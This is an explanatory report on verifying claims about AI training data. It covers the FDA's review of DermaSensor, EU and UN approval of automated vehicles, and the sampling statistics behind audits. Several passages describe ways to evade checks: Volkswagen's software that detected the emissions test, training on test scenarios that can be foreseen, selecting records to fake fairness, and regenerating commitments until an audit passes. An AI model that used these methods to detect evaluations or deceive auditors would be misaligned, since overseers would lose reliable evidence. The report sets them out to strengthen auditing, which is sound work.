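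The main test involved 1,005 patients with 1,579 lesions at 18 US and four Australian sites. Physicians scanned each lesion without seeing the device's result, then biopsied it, and two to five specialists checked the pathology. The device flagged 95.5% of the 224 high-risk lesions (its sensitivity), while the physicians on their own caught 83.0%. It also flagged about 79% of the harmless lesions, while the physicians flagged 46%. The FDA accepted the additional false positives because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary referral.

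The evidence for melanoma on darker skin is thin. The patients with skin types IV to VI had only 12 melanomas or severely atypical moles. The device caught ten and the physicians eight, which the FDA called "suggestive of a margin of safety". Ten out of 12 is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 55% to 95%. In another study, 77 physicians judged photographs before and after seeing the device's output. Their sensitivity for melanoma on type IV skin fell from 72.7% to 57.8% after they saw it, but that result came from only two lesions.

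How well the test data appear to cover patients also depends on the attribute chosen. Of the 1,005 test patients, 27% had skin types in the darker half of the scale, but only seven identified as Black or African American.

The FDA dealt with these gaps partly by restricting the device's use. It said physicians should not use the device on palms, on soles or under nails, where the makers had not tested it. Morales-Forero and colleagues pointed out that lesions in darker-skinned people frequently appear on the palms or soles. In its summary, the FDA also warns that there are fewer data on melanoma in skin types IV to VI, and tells physicians to rely mainly on their own clinical concern with these patients. According to Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation*, the agency required further testing in groups representative of the US population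 once the device was on sale.

### What inspectors can verify on site

The FDA can compare a clinical study with the records behind it. Under its bioresearch monitoring programme, inspectors visit device makers and the hospitals that ran their studies, pick patients from the submitted data, and look for the matching charts, consent forms and pathology reports. They can confirm that a patient existed, joined the study when the maker said and had a melanoma. Skin type is harder to check, because many charts do not record it and two experts may rate the same photograph differently.

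These inspections concentrate on the studies that support an application, which usually means the test data. Training images often come from hospital archives, with names removed to protect patients. If the company holds no key linking the images to patients, an inspector cannot trace an image back to a chart, which makes it harder to prove that the images are what the company says they are.

Inspectors can also examine a company's design records under the quality-system rules. At the invented company, those records would match the false 20% figure, because both are based on the same faulty labels.

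Deliberate deception is riskier for a company because knowingly making a false statement to the FDA is a federal crime, but it still happens. In February 2024 the agency warned device makers about a rise in unreliable data from outside testing laboratories, some of which had fabricated results or copied them from other devices' submissions. A reviewer can spot copied results by comparing submissions, but that comparison would not reveal that a developer had overstated its share of dark-skin images.

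### The European route

In the EU, the company would hire a notified body to assess its classifier under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Software that informs diagnosis is at least class IIa, the lower of the two middle risk classes. A missed melanoma can kill, so the classifier would probably be in class IIb or class III, the highest.

The notified body audits the company's quality system and examines its technical documentation and clinical evidence. For most devices in the middle classes, it reviews the files of only a sample of products. It must repeat the audit at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. It therefore has more regular opportunities to look at a company's records than the FDA gets from a typical 510(k) review.

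The Medical Device Regulation has no article specifically on training data. It requires sound software development and clinical evidence that suits the intended patients, and the notified body must work out what this means for AI. Notified bodies have published a common questionnaire that covers how device makers collected, labelled and divided their data. The notified body can also ask for more evidence or further tests. From August 2028, the AI Act will give it an explicit right to access the datasets where necessary.

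Outsiders see less of the European process than of the FDA's. Makers have to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices. In 2024 Jana Fehr and colleagues scored the public documentation of 14 AI radiology products certified in Europe. The products earned between 6.4% and 60.9% of the available points, and information about training data was one of the main omissions.

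### How many devices publish the makeup of their data?

The FDA publishes a summary for most of the devices it authorises, and several teams have counted what these summaries contain. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023. The researchers found no demographic characteristics of the study population for 95.5% of them and no assessment of bias for 91.3%. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites another review, of 692 devices from 1995 to 2023, in which 77.9% of the summaries had no demographic data and only 3.6% gave race or ethnicity. The two teams looked at nearly the same devices, so they presumably got different figures for missing demographic data because they defined demographic reporting differently.

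Summaries for newer devices seem to report patient demographics more often, though comparisons are rough because studies use different definitions. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) examined 168 devices authorised in 2024. Summaries for 73 of them (43.5%) gave the patients' sex, and summaries for 26 (15.5%) gave race or ethnicity.

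Breakdowns of accuracy by patient group are also uncommon. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) covers all 903 AI devices on the FDA's public list up to August 2024 and found a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Of those studies, 28.7% provided data by sex and 23.2% addressed age groups.

Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. They could find the number of test sites for only 41 devices, 12 of which had been tested at just one or two sites.

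These figures cover only what the public can see. FDA reviewers may have received more, since the summaries leave out some of what makers submit. But a hospital checking whether a device suits its own patients usually has only the published material and whatever the maker will tell it.

### Why regulators lean on an independent test

Testing the finished device lets a regulator avoid some of the hardest parts of verifying a coverage claim, because it doesn't have to settle the dataset question or the model question first. Even if the invented company had trained its model on a different dataset from the one it showed reviewers, the test would still measure the accuracy of the model it will sell.

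Test sets are also much smaller than training sets, so makers can label them more accurately. DermaSensor's maker could get a biopsy of each of 1,579 lesions, which would be impractical for 500,000 archived photographs. Wrong diagnoses harm patients whatever the proportions in the training data, so it makes sense for a regulator to measure the errors directly.

Test data also have to fit the patients, so someone has to decide which patients belong in the test set and whether there are enough of each kind. Manufacturers normally make these choices, run the tests and keep the test data away from their own developers. An outside body can hold the test data instead. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, a publicly funded US archive, sets aside some of its images for this purpose.

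A test can also miss a fault that it shares with the training data. Dermatologists often photograph suspicious lesions next to a ruler, so a model may learn to associate rulers with melanoma. If the test photographs come from the same clinics, the model will score well by relying on the rulers. The FDA therefore prefers test data from different sites.

Accuracy on a test set also does not show that patients benefit. The title of a 2026 study gives its count: *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

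### Does the makeup of training data predict accuracy?

Buyers care about coverage claims largely because they assume that a model will be more accurate for groups that are well represented in its training data. Experiments support this assumption most clearly when a group is missing or nearly missing from the data. In 2021 Matthew Groh and colleagues trained classifiers on a collection of 16,577 photographs of skin conditions and found that they were most accurate on skin types similar to those in the training images.

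Agostina Larrazabal and colleagues (2020) varied the share of women in the training data of chest X-ray classifiers from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. The classifiers generally did worst on a sex that was absent from training. Even when a sex made up 25% of the data, average accuracy for that sex was significantly lower than with balanced data.

Adding data from missing patient groups can help. Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested three skin-disease classifiers on 656 images with diagnoses confirmed by pathology. All three were less accurate on skin types V and VI than on types I and II. The team could retrain two of them, and further training on some of the 656 images closed the accuracy gap.

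Other experiments found no such simple relationship. Eike Petersen and colleagues (2022) varied the proportion of women in brain scans used to train detectors of Alzheimer's disease. A simple statistical model was equally accurate whatever the proportion. A neural network generally improved for both women and men as the share of women rose, even though fewer of the training scans came from men.

Nina Weng and colleagues (2023) found that models' accuracy on chest X-rays still differed between men and women when both sexes were equally represented. The gaps also varied strongly between two public datasets. The team suspected that breast tissue might be obscuring the lungs, but cropping it out did not remove the gaps. Ralf Raumanns and colleagues (2024) found that including male patients in skin lesion data improved the results for men even when women were the majority.

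Balanced data may not equalise accuracy across groups, because a disease looks different in one group or because that group's images or labels are worse. A fix that works at one hospital may also fail at another. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2024) corrected medical-imaging models for unequal performance between groups and found that the improvement often did not carry over to data from other sites.

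The DermaSensor device did better on darker skin than its training data would suggest. Few of its training patients were known to have darker skin, but CancerNetwork (2024) reported an analysis in which it caught 96% of cancers in skin types I to III and 92% in types IV to VI. The second figure comes from only 48 cancers, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. The maker had also tuned the algorithm on a second dataset in which 27% of patients had types IV to VI, which may have helped.

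These studies give reason to worry about a group that is almost absent from the training data, but much less reason to think that a particular percentage guarantees a particular accuracy. The invented company has 60,000 dark-skin images, not the 100,000 it claimed, and none of these experiments shows how much the missing 40,000 would matter. The quality and variety of the 60,000 could easily matter more.

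### When tests alone are not enough

The best argument for checking the training data anyway is that some groups are too rare to test well. DermaSensor's main study was large for the field but included only one melanoma or severely atypical mole in a patient with type VI skin. To find 50, a maker would need to run a much larger study or seek out such patients. Without such a study, finding that the training data include almost no one from the group is a useful warning that the device may be unreliable for them.

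Regulators can ask for missing evidence after a device goes on sale. The FDA's outside advisers on skin-lesion devices unanimously supported including patients of all skin types in studies, but would let a maker sell a device even if it could not cover every type beforehand. The advisers worried that companies might then lose the motivation to collect data from darker-skinned patients, and some wanted the FDA to require such studies. The 2026 order requires data collected after sale, unless the FDA decides the earlier evidence makes this unnecessary.

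Checking the training data can also help explain why a device fails a test. If a classifier misses melanomas on dark skin, the maker cannot work out what to fix from the test result alone. The training records might show that there were hardly any such melanomas, that they all came from one hospital with a poor camera, or that the labels were wrong. The maker would need to add patients to fix the first problem, add sites to fix the second and relabel the data to fix the third.

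Wrong labels can also distort the test. In the invented company's training data, 44% of the images labelled as dark skin really show light skin. Suppose the company sorted its test patients with the same software, which made the same errors, and that the classifier catches 90% of cancers on light skin but only 75% on dark skin. The mislabelled patients would raise the reported figure for dark skin to about 82%, so the gap between the groups would appear to be about eight percentage points instead of 15.

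## How do vehicle regulators judge whether driving data cover the road?

Vehicle regulators, like medical device regulators, rely mainly on tests of the finished product. One advantage they have is that the maker of an automated vehicle must state in writing the conditions in which the vehicle can drive itself, so an auditor could compare the training data with that statement. However, European and UN approval rules concentrate on the maker's procedures, its safety argument and the vehicle's behaviour, not on the recordings used to train the vehicle.

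### The operational design domain

An automated vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to operate. A shuttle's ODD might be the streets of one town at up to 50 km/h, by day or night, in dry weather or rain but not in snow. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, the maker sets these limits. The vehicle must recognise rain, snow, fog, time of day, light, lane markings, the type of road and, where relevant, the geographical area. When it reaches a limit, it must bring itself to a safe stop. With DermaSensor, by contrast, the FDA could only tell physicians not to use the device on palms and soles.

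A maker with no recordings of snow can therefore exclude snow from the ODD instead of collecting some. This makes the population question easier than it is for the invented skin-lesion company, which cannot stop a clinic from photographing an unusual patient. But an ODD lists the conditions a vehicle may meet without giving their frequency, so a coverage claim also has to state amounts of data. The shuttle's maker might claim that its final training set contains 20,000 hours of driving in the town, including at least 2,000 hours in rain and 500 hours in rain after dark. An auditor could compare the 10% share of rain with the town's weather records to judge representativeness, and the 500 hours with an agreed minimum to judge coverage.

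The unit of counting matters here as much as it does for skin lesions. A camera that takes ten frames a second collects 600 almost identical images while the shuttle waits for a minute at a red light. A maker that counts images could therefore make a few wet-weather journeys look like a large collection.

### Pairs of conditions

Even a simple ODD contains many combinations. Suppose a maker describes each recording by five conditions with four values each.

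| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather | Dry, light rain, heavy rain, fog |
| Light | Day, dusk, lit night, unlit night |
| Road | City street, suburban street, rural road, motorway |
| Traffic | Empty, light, heavy, stationary |
| Nearest road user | Car, lorry, motorcyclist, pedestrian |

Five conditions with four values each give 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 full combinations. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values, such as heavy rain with an unlit night. The five conditions form ten pairs, and each pair of conditions has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 160 in total. Each recording covers ten of these, and 16 well-chosen recordings can cover all 160 exactly once.

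Those 16 recordings leave out 1,008 of the 1,024 full combinations. They also contain only 160 of the 640 possible groups of three values. The data could include heavy rain on an unlit night, a pedestrian in heavy rain and a pedestrian on an unlit night, but not a pedestrian in heavy rain on an unlit night. Requiring more recordings of each pair does not solve the problem. If an auditor required 30, the maker could record the same 16 combinations 30 times each.

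Some evidence supports checking pairs of conditions. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied failures in several kinds of software and found that one or two conditions triggered most of them, and none needed more than six. But they studied conventional programs, in which a fault usually sits in a particular line of code. A neural network that detects pedestrians may get gradually worse as rain, darkness and glare add up, so checking pairs provides weaker evidence for such a network.

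### How the EU approves a driverless vehicle

In the EU, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. The 2022 rules cover driverless vehicles that operate in a predefined area, run between two fixed points or park themselves. An amendment in force since March 2026 lifted limits on the number of vehicles, making mass-produced self-parking cars possible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

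The authority audits the maker's safety management system, meaning the procedures the company uses to design, test, release and monitor its vehicles. The resulting certificate lasts for up to three years. The maker must also show that it audits these procedures internally, for example every two years, and that its suppliers have suitable procedures.

The authority then examines the maker's argument that the vehicle is safe. The maker must show that it poses no more risk than a human-driven vehicle in comparable service, both overall and in each scenario that matters for safety. Officials spot-check whether the argument is logical and whether the vehicle's functions follow it. They also check that the planned tests cover the chosen scenarios reasonably well, and they may set minimum coverage thresholds. These thresholds apply to the tests, so a maker could meet them with a poor training set.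 The maker can keep its confidential hazard analysis on its own premises but must let officials inspect it there.

Physical tests come next. The authority chooses which functions to test on a track and may add scenarios that the rules do not list. It simulates faults in individual components and observes the vehicle in real traffic.

Once the vehicle is in service, the maker must collect data on safety incidents and report the relevant ones. The vehicle records the time, position and software version whenever it starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. An investigator could match those records with weather data and find, for example, that emergency stops are concentrated in rain at dusk. The investigator would then have reason to ask how much driving in rain at dusk the training set contained.

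### The UN regulation

The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted a similar set of rules on 24 June 2026. The new UN Regulation 185 is not yet in force, and the Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027 as its start date. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gave the countries that are party to the underlying agreement six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January, except in countries that have objected or chosen not to apply it yet.

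The UN rules require the vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). To show this, the maker must give the authority a safety case to review, which is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. Session reports in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describe rules that depend more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but it gives the authority few fixed numbers to use in challenging a maker's account.

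The forum also adopted a parallel global regulation for countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles instead of applying for approval. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country decides through its own procedures whether to put all or part of the regulation into national law. For now, the agency is updating its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until July 2027.

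### Do any of these checks reach the training data?

The EU's list of what a maker must submit with its application includes sensors, maps, software design, test methods and results, but has no entry for training data. A maker whose vehicle uses continuous learning must document its data processing, but officials receive only a description, not the recordings. They can identify which software version was driving from its identification number, but not which data the maker used to train it.

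The AI Act's rights of access to full datasets do not apply directly to vehicles, because the Act leaves vehicles to their own approval rules. It only requires the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those on data, into account when writing new vehicle rules.

The UN rules do not seem to include a separate check of training data either. NHTSA listed six groups of provisions in the draft of the parallel regulation, such as those on the safety case and the test environment, and none was about training data. An authority that reviews a safety case could still ask why the maker expects its pedestrian detector to work in fog. The maker might cite the number of foggy recordings it used, but the authority would then have to trust that count or find a way to check it.

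Several participants in the UN's work have tried to get it to address data. In 2023 a British expert raised the need for provisions on training data in draft guidance on AI in vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes regulatory documents. WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, submitted a *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025). In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that makers should have an AI management system covering the whole life of their data. The proposal takes an organisational standpoint and does not include AI tests for each product. Officials would audit a maker's procedures for collecting recordings in fog, for example, but would not necessarily count the recordings. The working group expects to finish its final draft amendments to the UN rules by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

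### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of datasets

The most detailed expectations come from ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a voluntary specification. It covers AI in safety-related vehicle systems and addresses the quality and completeness of data as part of the evidence for safety. Developers derive requirements for a dataset from what the vehicle must do, design and build the dataset to meet them, check it, and maintain it. If a shuttle must detect pedestrians at dusk, its maker should specify which recordings of them it needs and how accurate the labels must be.

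In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm apply this approach to the systems that interpret a vehicle's sensor data. They follow a dataset through collection, labelling, selection and maintenance, and analyse which hazards its shortcomings could cause. Under this approach, a missing group of recordings is a safety problem that the maker has to trace and reduce.

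The specification leaves the developer to decide how many recordings are enough, because this depends on the vehicle and its ODD. It also gives outsiders no right to see the recordings. It helps an auditor mainly because a developer who follows it will have requirements in writing, such as 500 hours of night driving in rain, and records of how it checked them. An auditor with access to the data could test those records against a sample of the recordings.

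### Why driving more miles was not enough

A maker could in principle use test driving alone to show that its vehicles are safe, without showing that its data cover the road. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated in 2016 how much driving this would take. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A vehicle with the same death rate would have about a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, so a maker would have to drive that far without one to say, with 95% confidence, that its vehicles' death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, or for about 400 years.

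Some fleets are now much larger. Waymo, an American robotaxi operator, passed 100 million miles without a human driver in July 2025. But makers update their software often, so it is hard to say how much evidence miles driven with an old version provide about a new one. Most miles are also uneventful, and miles driven in dry weather are poor evidence about heavy rain, however many there are.

Makers therefore turned to scenarios and simulation. In a simulator, engineers can make a pedestrian step out from behind a parked van thousands of times, varying the speed, distance and light, whereas a test driver might wait years to meet that situation once. Under the European Commission's rules, a maker that relies on simulation must show that the results agree with physical tests, and it cannot substitute simulation for the physical tests the rules require. People also have to choose the scenarios,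 and a company that overlooked a hazard when collecting training data may overlook it again when writing them.

### When the maker can foresee the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a carmaker exploiting a predictable test. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The emission controls worked fully during the test but not on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

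Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen admitted the deception to US regulators in September 2015. That month the US Environmental Protection Agency warned carmakers that it might also test cars in ways it had not announced. The EU, which had already been preparing emissions tests on public roads, made them compulsory for new models from September 2017. Since September 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars already on the market and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

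The maker of an automated vehicle could benefit from a foreseeable test even without hidden software. If it knew the track scenarios, it could train the vehicle on thousands of recordings of them, and the vehicle might pass while still driving badly in situations that the authority did not test. The authority can guard against this by adding unlisted scenarios, as long as the maker does not learn of them in advance. But even a surprise test measures only how the vehicle drives, so it could not confirm that the shuttle's maker had 500 hours of recordings in rain after dark.

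## How much can an auditor learn from a random sample of the data?

An auditor can expose a large error in a developer's claim about a group's share of a dataset by checking a few hundred randomly chosen records, whether the dataset holds thousands of records or billions. Estimating the share of a rare group takes a much larger sample, and the result also depends on how accurately the auditor labels the records. The developer must have no influence over which records the auditor checks.

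### Testing the 20%

Suppose the auditor opens 400 of the invented skin-lesion company's 500,000 images and labels them all correctly. If the claimed 20% were true, the auditor would expect to find 80 dark-skin images, give or take some luck. The standard deviation measures how far luck typically moves the count. For a sample of n records and a share p, it is

√(n × p × (1 − p)),

which here comes to √(400 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 8. But the true share is 12%, so the auditor will find about 48. That is 32 fewer than expected, or four standard deviations, and a dataset that really had 20% would give such a low count less than once in 10,000 audits.

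The auditor should set a pass mark before drawing the sample. With a pass mark of 67 dark-skin images, the auditor would wrongly reject a dataset with 20% dark-skin images about 5% of the time and wrongly accept the one with 12% about 0.3% of the time. Both risks are much smaller than in an audit of 100 images.

The same 400 images also give an estimate of the true share. Its 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n), where p is the share found in the sample and n is the number of images, so a count of 48 gives an estimate of 12%, plus or minus 3.2 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many images, so detecting a small exaggeration requires a large sample. The table shows how many images the auditor needs to test the 20% claim with a 5% risk of each kind of error, and how long checking them takes at ten seconds an image.

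| True share | Images needed | Labelling time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 220 | 37 minutes |
| 15% | 620 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 18% | 4,200 | 12 hours |
| 19% | 17,000 | 47 hours |

The size of the dataset hardly affects the margin of error. Each time the auditor draws an image, the chance that it shows dark skin is 12%, however many images remain unopened. Strictly, an auditor who never draws the same record twice should multiply the margin by √((N − n) / (N − 1)), where N is the number of records in the dataset and n is the number sampled. For 400 images out of 500,000, this factor is 0.9996. For a dataset of only 5,000 images it is 0.96, which narrows the margin from 3.2 points to 3.1. An auditor can therefore check a very large collection of text by sampling about as many documents as a small one would need.

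### Groups too rare to turn up

If a group makes up a share p of the dataset, the chance that a sample of n records contains none of it is (1 − p)^n. An auditor who finds none can be 95% confident that the share is below the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the sample size gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

To show that a share is below 1%, the auditor has to find none in 299 records. A bound of 0.1% takes 2,995.

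Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the upper limit on the true rate as 1 − α^(1/n), where n is the number of patients and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. This is very close to 3/n, known as the rule of three. Regulators expect drug companies to use this rule, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If none of 3,000 patients has liver failure, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000.

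If the skin-lesion company claimed that at least 1% of its images showed type VI skin, an auditor who found none in a random sample of 299 could reject the claim. But a group with a tiny share can still have good coverage, since 0.1% of 500,000 images is 500. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one image from a group that just meets a threshold of 30 images, the auditor would have to open about 47,500 images.

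The company can prove coverage with less work by handing over 30 such images and Merkle proofs that they belong to the dataset it committed to. The auditor then checks that the images show the right group and are not copies of one another. The company can choose the images itself because it claims only that at least 30 exist.

### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the dataset into groups (strata) and draws a random sample from each. The auditor can use the company's own labels to define the strata, even though many are wrong. The company labelled 100,000 images as showing dark skin, and 56,000 of them do. It labelled the other 400,000 as showing light skin, but 4,000 of them show dark skin.

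Suppose the auditor opens 200 images from each stratum and relabels them. On average, 112 of the first 200 (56%) and two of the second 200 (1%) will show dark skin. The auditor weights each result by the size of its stratum:

0.2 × 56% + 0.8 × 1% = 12%.

Simply adding the two samples together would give 114 out of 400, or 28.5%, because dark-skin images are heavily over-represented among those opened.

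The margin of error is now about 1.8 points instead of 3.2. A simple random sample would need about 1,300 images to do as well. The auditor also learns that most of the company's mistakes are among the images it labelled as dark skin. Wrong labels make the strata less useful but do not bias the estimate if the company commits to each image's stratum before the auditor draws the sample.

Stratifying also helps with small groups. If 2% of the images show dark-skinned palms and soles, a simple random sample of 400 would contain about eight. If the company has recorded skin type and body site, the auditor can draw 100 from that stratum and check them for diagnosis, image quality or hospital.

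### When the auditor's labels are wrong too

The auditor will probably make labelling mistakes as well. Suppose 12% of the images show dark skin, and the auditor's staff recognise 90% of those (their sensitivity) and 95% of the light-skin images (their specificity). They will correctly mark 10.8% of all images as dark and wrongly add 5% of the light-skin ones, which is another 4.4% of the total, so the auditor will measure 15.2% instead of 12%. Opening 40,000 images would make the margin of error very small, but the auditor would still get 15.2%.

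If the auditor knows the two error rates, a formula published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 corrects the result:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the formula gives (0.152 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.102 / 0.85 = 12%. The company's software had a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 90%, so the same formula corrects its claimed 20% to 12% as well.

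The correction makes the estimate less precise. For 400 images, the margin of error is 3.2 points with perfect labels and 4.1 after dividing by 0.85. The auditor also has to estimate the error rates, usually by having better judges relabel some images. If the claim defines dark skin by the ratings of three dermatologists, their ratings are correct by definition, and cheaper staff can label the rest. Estimating the staff's error rates from 200 dark-skin and 200 light-skin images would widen the margin to about 5.2 points, which is still narrow enough to rule out 20%.

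Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, show that a small validation study can leave a corrected estimate imprecise. Of 225 pregnant women in an East African survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors reduced this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty arose because the test's specificity had been measured on only 32 uninfected people. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that the original formula for the confidence interval also performs poorly. Edwards and colleagues list alternatives, including repeatedly resampling both the main data and the validation data.

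An auditor who does not know the error rates can try a plausible range. If sensitivity is between 80% and 100% and specificity is between 90% and 100%, a reading of 15.2% could mean a true share anywhere from 5.8% to 19%, before allowing for chance variation in the sample. Some combinations give a negative share, which suggests that the assumed error rates are wrong. If the staff mark light and dark images as dark equally often, their labels contain no information about skin tone, and the formula divides by zero.

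Error rates can also differ within one dataset. *Skin Deep* (2023) found that people's skin-tone labels were sensitive to the type of image. Suppose two hospitals each have 12% dark-skin images, but one takes bright photographs and the other takes dim ones. The auditor's staff have a sensitivity of 90% on both, but a specificity of 99% on the bright photographs and 85% on the dim ones. They would report 11.7% for the first hospital and 24% for the second. Correcting both figures with a single specificity of 95% would give 7.9% and 22.4%, so the auditor would have to measure the error rates separately for each hospital.

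Small disagreements between labellers matter most near the dividing line between light and dark skin. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) compared photographers' and crowdworkers' labels with those intended by the designer of the ten-shade Monk scale, and counted labels within one shade as agreeing. That tolerance would be too generous for the company's claim, because changing an image's label from type III to type IV reclassifies it from light skin to dark.

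### Attributes nobody recorded

The auditor can judge skin tone from a photograph, but not whether the patient identifies as Black. Skin tone is a poor substitute for self-reported race, because most of the darker-skinned patients in DermaSensor's main test did not identify as Black or African American.

The hospitals could ask the sampled patients their race, but some would not reply. If 300 of 400 patients answered and 36 of them were Black, the share of Black patients in the sample could be anywhere from 9% (if none of the other 100 were Black) to 34% (if all of them were). The auditor could narrow this range only by assuming something about the patients who did not answer.

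An auditor can also infer race from other information. US consumer-finance officials have estimated borrowers' race from surnames and addresses, because lenders generally may not ask about race outside mortgage lending. Such estimates are error-prone labels, and the correction needs separate error rates for each group and region because the rates differ between them. The method also requires names and addresses, which hospitals usually remove before sharing photographs.

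In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection also covers sensitive facts that can be deduced from other data. An auditor who guesses ethnicity from surnames therefore needs a legal basis. The AI Act's permission to use such data to counter bias would not solve this, because the Act's safeguards keep other parties from accessing the data.

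### Duplicates, patients and tokens

Copies of the same record can inflate a group's share. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) used Fitzpatrick17k, the collection of 16,577 photographs on which Matthew Groh and colleagues had trained their classifiers. Removing duplicates left 11,394. In the part with detailed annotations, images of skin types V and VI fell by 43%, from 424 to 242, while images of types I and II fell by 23%. The dark-skin share of images with a known skin type dropped from 13.5% to 11.2%.

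A small random sample rarely reveals duplicates. If the company replaced 40,000 of its light-skin images with copies of dark-skin ones, 20% of its files would show dark skin, but a sample of 400 would have only about a 1 in 40 chance of containing both an image and its copy. The auditor would need to sample about 4,300 images for a 95% chance of finding at least one such pair. It would be better to have software search the whole dataset for near-copies of each sampled image, though this requires some form of access to all the files.

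A random sample of images overrepresents patients with many photographs, so a patient with 20 is twice as likely to be picked as one with ten. To estimate the share of patients with a given skin tone, the auditor can draw from a list of patients, or draw images and weight each by one divided by the number of images of that patient. More photographs of the same person add almost nothing about skin tone, so 400 images, 16 from each of 25 patients, provide about as much information as one image from each patient.

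For text, the main choice is between counting documents and counting tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. Suppose 5% of a developer's documents are in Swahili and average 400 tokens, while the others average 1,000. Swahili makes up only 2.1% of the tokens. An auditor who wants to estimate the share of tokens can select documents with a probability proportional to their length. The developer should also name the software that splits its text into tokens, because different programs split the same Swahili sentence into different numbers of pieces.

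### Who draws the sample

None of these calculations holds if the developer picks the records. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, studied an organisation that publishes some of its records as evidence that its decisions are fair. They built an algorithm that selects records to make the organisation look fair, and showed mathematically and in experiments that outsiders would find the fraud hard to detect. The skin-lesion company could do something simpler and hand over 80 dark-skin and 320 light-skin images, all of them genuine and with valid Merkle proofs.

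To prevent this, the company has to commit to its dataset before anyone knows which images the auditor will open:

1. The company publishes the Merkle root and the number of images.
2. The company and the auditor agree to use a random number that a public source will release later. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, publishes a new one every minute.
3. A hash function turns this number into 400 positions between 1 and 500,000. Anyone can repeat this step.
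4. The company opens the images at those positions, and the auditor counts any that it refuses or fails to open as light skin.

The protection fails if the company knows the random number before it publishes the root, because it can then work out which 400 positions the auditor will check. About 48 of them would already hold dark-skin images, so the company would only have to swap another 32 into place before building the tree. The auditor would then find exactly 80, and every check would succeed.

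The auditor should not save time by calculating the sample positions from the root itself. The company could then get a new root, and so a new sample, by changing one of the random numbers it adds to its records before hashing. About one sample in 300 from the 12% dataset would reach the pass mark of 67, so the company could expect to find a favourable root after a few hundred attempts. The same problem arises if the company is allowed to withdraw from failed audits and start again in private.

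Even a properly drawn sample answers only the dataset question, because the company may have trained its model on other images.

### China's standard for generative AI

China already has a national standard that prescribes random samples of training data. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation by a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. An appendix "for reference" gives the methods for assessing training data, including these:

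| What the assessors check | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted content, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | 96% pass |
| Unwanted content, by software | 10% of each type of data | 98% pass |
| Personal information without consent or another legal basis | 4,000 items | None |
| Records of how the developer collected its own data | 1,000 items | All have records |
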